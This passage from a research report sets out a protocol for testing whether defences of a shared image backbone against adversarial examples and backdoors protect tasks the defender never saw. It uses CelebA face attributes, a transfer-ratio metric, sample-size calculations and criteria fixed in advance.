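This design suits adversarial training. With a cleaner that uses no labels, the second and third models would differ only in the cleaner's settings, such as how much noise it adds. The tester would choose the setting that works best on the visible tasks for the second model, and the one that works best on all tasks, including the hidden ones, for the third. If the defence includes a detector, the tester should count an altered photograph as safe when the system rejects it or answers correctly. The detector must have a fixed limit on false alarms, because otherwise one that rejects every photograph would get a perfect score.

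Two attackers then target each model. One has the same access as the attacker in the 2024 experiment and uses an adaptive version of the forgetting attack. This attacker retrains a copy of the defended backbone and accounts for any cleaner or detector when searching for a harmful change.

An attacker with several visible tasks can also choose the attack's settings better than Zhe and colleagues did. The attacker can leave one visible task out of the retraining, attack that task and check the damage. The settings that work best across several such trials are a reasonable choice for the real target.

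The other attacker also has the hidden head and the correct answers for the hidden task. They can follow that head's gradient, and they can still use the forgetting attack. For each photograph, the tester should count whichever attack does the most harm. This attacker should never do worse than the one without the head. If they do, the search has gone wrong, and the tester needs to fix it before drawing conclusions.

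Both attackers should have the same budget ε and the same limit on damage to the visible tasks. A limit of two percentage points per task would be more realistic than the 10 allowed in 2024.

The tester also needs three separate sets of photographs, one for training the models, one for the attacker's retraining and rehearsals, and one used only to measure the results. This prevents the attacker's copy from memorising the answers to the test. CelebA has many photographs of each celebrity, so no person should appear in more than one set.

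Finally, the test set should contain equal numbers of "yes" and "no" photographs for the task under attack. Only about 2% of the faces in CelebA are bald, so a head that always answered "no" when asked whether a face is bald would be about 98% accurate on a random sample, and no attack could appear to lower its accuracy much.

### The transfer ratio

The result of each comparison can be expressed as a transfer ratio, which is the protection gained on the hidden task divided by the protection gained on the visible ones:

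transfer ratio = (hidden accuracy with defence − hidden accuracy without) / (visible accuracy with defence − visible accuracy without)

All four figures are robust accuracies, and those for visible tasks are averages over the visible tasks. To measure robust accuracy on a visible task, the tester makes that task the target and gives the attacker the same kind of access as for the hidden task.

Suppose the hidden task and the visible tasks all score 20% under attack without a defence. With the defence, the visible tasks score 60% and the hidden task scores 30%. The visible tasks have gained 40 points and the hidden task 10, so the ratio is 10/40 = 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that the hidden task gained as much as the visible ones, 0 that it gained nothing, and a negative ratio that the defence made the hidden task easier to attack.

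A single ratio can mix the effect of hiding a task with the effect of the task being hard to protect. In the example, suppose the hidden task reaches only 35% even when the defence covers it. Leaving it out then lowers that figure by just 5 points, and most of the gap between 30% and 60% exists because the task is hard to protect. Tasks are likely to differ often in how hard they are to protect. In the 2024 experiment, the same attack left accuracy much lower for wavy hair than for black hair, although neither task was defended.

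The solution is to test every task both hidden and visible. With 40 attributes, each one is hidden once and visible in the other 39 rotations. The tester divides the average gain of all 40 tasks when hidden by their average gain when visible, so an unusually difficult task lowers both averages. Averaging before dividing also keeps tasks that the defence barely helps from distorting the result. For example, a task that gains 3 points when hidden and 1 point when visible has a ratio of 3, even though both gains are small.

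The full set of rotations needs 42 models, because every rotation uses the same undefended model and the same fully defended model. The tester can also take the scores on visible tasks from the fully defended model, since its defence covers only one more task than the others, and so avoid attacking all 39 visible tasks in every model.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues split the classes of CIFAR-100 into two halves, and their experiment gives a rough ratio of 0.63. But part of the gap between the halves could be due to one half being harder, unless the experiment is also run with the roles swapped.

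The two attackers need separate ratios. The invented results below, for one hidden task, show why.

| Model | Robust accuracy, attacker without the hidden head | Robust accuracy, attacker with the hidden head |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40% | 5% |
| Defence ignores the task | 70% | 10% |
| Defence covers the task | 75% | 50% |

The ratio here is the gain when the defence ignores the task divided by the gain when the defence covers it. For the attacker without the head, the ratio is 30/35, or 0.86, and the protection seems to carry over almost completely. For the attacker with the head, it is 5/45, or 0.11, so the defence would be useful only until somebody obtained the head or collected enough labelled data to train a substitute. Even the undefended model is 35 points more accurate when the attacker lacks the head, so the defence does not cause that difference.

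### How many photographs and how many tasks?

The tester needs enough photographs to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose the hidden task's true robust accuracy is 50% in one model and 60% in another. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing one that does. The number of photographs needed for each model is then approximately

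*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two risks. With 0.5 and 0.6, this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 photographs per model are enough. Detecting a difference of five points instead of ten would require about four times as many. Testing both models on the same photographs usually reduces the number, because their results can then be compared photograph by photograph. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs, so it should have enough for most attributes.

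The number of tasks limits a test much more than the number of photographs does. With 390 photographs of smiling and unsmiling people, a tester can learn whether a defence protects the smiling task. More photographs would make that answer more precise but wouldn't show whether the defence protects another task, such as recognising wavy hair. To generalise to hidden tasks, the tester has to treat each task as one observation.

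Suppose the ratios for individual tasks typically differ from their average by 0.3. With five tasks, as in the 2024 face experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the average would extend about 0.37 on either side, so a measured average of 0.5 would be compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. With 40 tasks, the interval would extend only about 0.10 each way.

That assumes the 40 tasks are independent, which they are not. CelebA has separate labels for goatees, moustaches and faces without a beard. A defence that covers two of these probably does a lot for the third, even if the third is officially hidden. If the results for any two tasks had a correlation of just 0.1, the 40 tasks would provide about as much information as

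40 / (1 + 39 × 0.1) ≈ 8

independent ones. The interval would then extend about 0.25 on either side. The tester should therefore also report how the ratio depends on the relationship between the hidden task and the nearest visible one.

The test also needs to vary the number of visible tasks, because a defence that covers more tasks constrains more directions in the features. Repeating the rotations with one, five and 39 visible attributes would show how quickly protection grows as tasks are added. The tester could also record each backbone's sensitivity score and check whether it predicts the result.

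Training the same model twice can give different results. When Abad and colleagues ran each of their backdoor defences ten times with the same settings, the attack success rate varied considerably for more than half of the defences. Training each of the 42 models three times would produce 126 models, which is a lot of work but feasible. The review's 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing in total, an average of about an hour and a half each.

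Even then, the result would apply only to attributes of celebrity faces. Repeating the test on other collections, such as the street scenes and indoor photographs from the multi-task experiments, would show whether the answer is similar elsewhere. Those collections have fewer tasks, so their results would be less precise.

### The same test for backdoors

For backdoors, the attacker plants a trigger that changes the answer to the hidden task but not the answers to the visible tasks. The tester then compares three cases: no defence, a defender with only the visible heads and their labelled data, and a defender who also has the hidden head and its data.

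The score is now the attack success rate, so protection means a fall in that rate:

transfer ratio = (fall when the defender lacks the task) / (fall when the defender has the task)

Suppose the trigger works 95% of the time without a defence. A defender who uses only the visible tasks reduces this to 75%, and one who also has the hidden task reduces it to 15%. The ratio of the two reductions is 20/80, or 0.25.

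The tester should exclude photographs that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, because the model would assign them to that class without any trigger. The tester should also try the trigger on a clean model, because one trigger in the model-merging experiments often worked without any planted backdoor.

The test must again target each task in turn. The triggers must all be the same size, which they were not in the main *BadMerging* tests, and the backdoors must be equally effective before any defence is applied.

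As with adversarial examples, the tester needs two attackers. One has the hidden head and its data, and the other has only the name of a class and a few pictures of it. Both should know which defence they face and adapt the backdoor to it.

Testing detectors that inspect a whole model requires a much larger experiment. A detector gives one result per model, so each model counts as one observation, however many photographs the tester has. The tester would need about 390 backdoored models in each group to distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 60%, but fewer than 40 to distinguish 50% from 80%. DECREE and LMSanitator were each tested on hundreds of models, so even the larger experiment is possible for small models. The tester also needs clean models to set each detector's alarm threshold so that all detectors have the same rate of false alarms.

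Accuracy on ordinary photographs matters even more in this version, because a repair that destroys the hidden task can also stop the backdoor, as I-BAU did on ImageNet. The tester should set a limit on lost accuracy, perhaps five points per task, and count a defence as failing on any task where it loses more.

### Deciding in advance what counts as an answer

A tester who chooses the criteria after seeing the results can describe almost any outcome as a success, so it is better to publish the criteria beforehand, along with the task list, the attacks and the budget.

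The defence first has to work on the visible tasks. A reasonable requirement is that it raises their robust accuracy by at least 20 points against the attacker with full access or, in the backdoor version, lowers the attack success rate by at least 20 points. Without this requirement, a defence that gains only two points on every task would have a perfect transfer ratio despite being nearly useless.

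For defences that meet this requirement, the verdict could depend on the 95% confidence interval for the transfer ratio:

| Does the defence protect hidden tasks? | Confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| Yes | Entirely above 0.8 |
| Partly | Entirely between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| No | Entirely below 0.2 |
| Undecided | Crosses 0.2 or 0.8 |

The boundaries are a matter of judgement, and somebody protecting medical data might demand more than 0.8. With these boundaries, the five tasks in the earlier example would not be enough. The interval would be about 0.74 wide and could not fit between 0.2 and 0.8, so the result could never be "partly". With 40 independent tasks, the interval would be about 0.2 wide.

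The average can be high even when some tasks get no protection, and the owner of a hidden task cares whether that particular task is protected. A "yes" should therefore also require reasonable protection for nearly every task. For example, at least 36 of the 40 tasks could be required to gain at least half as much protection when hidden as when the defence covers them. If the average is high but fewer than 36 tasks meet this threshold, the verdict should be "partly".

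The test may give different results for the two attackers, in which case the tester should report both. If the defence protects the hidden task against the attacker without the hidden head but not against the attacker with it, the owner can rely on the defence only as long as the head and its data stay secret.
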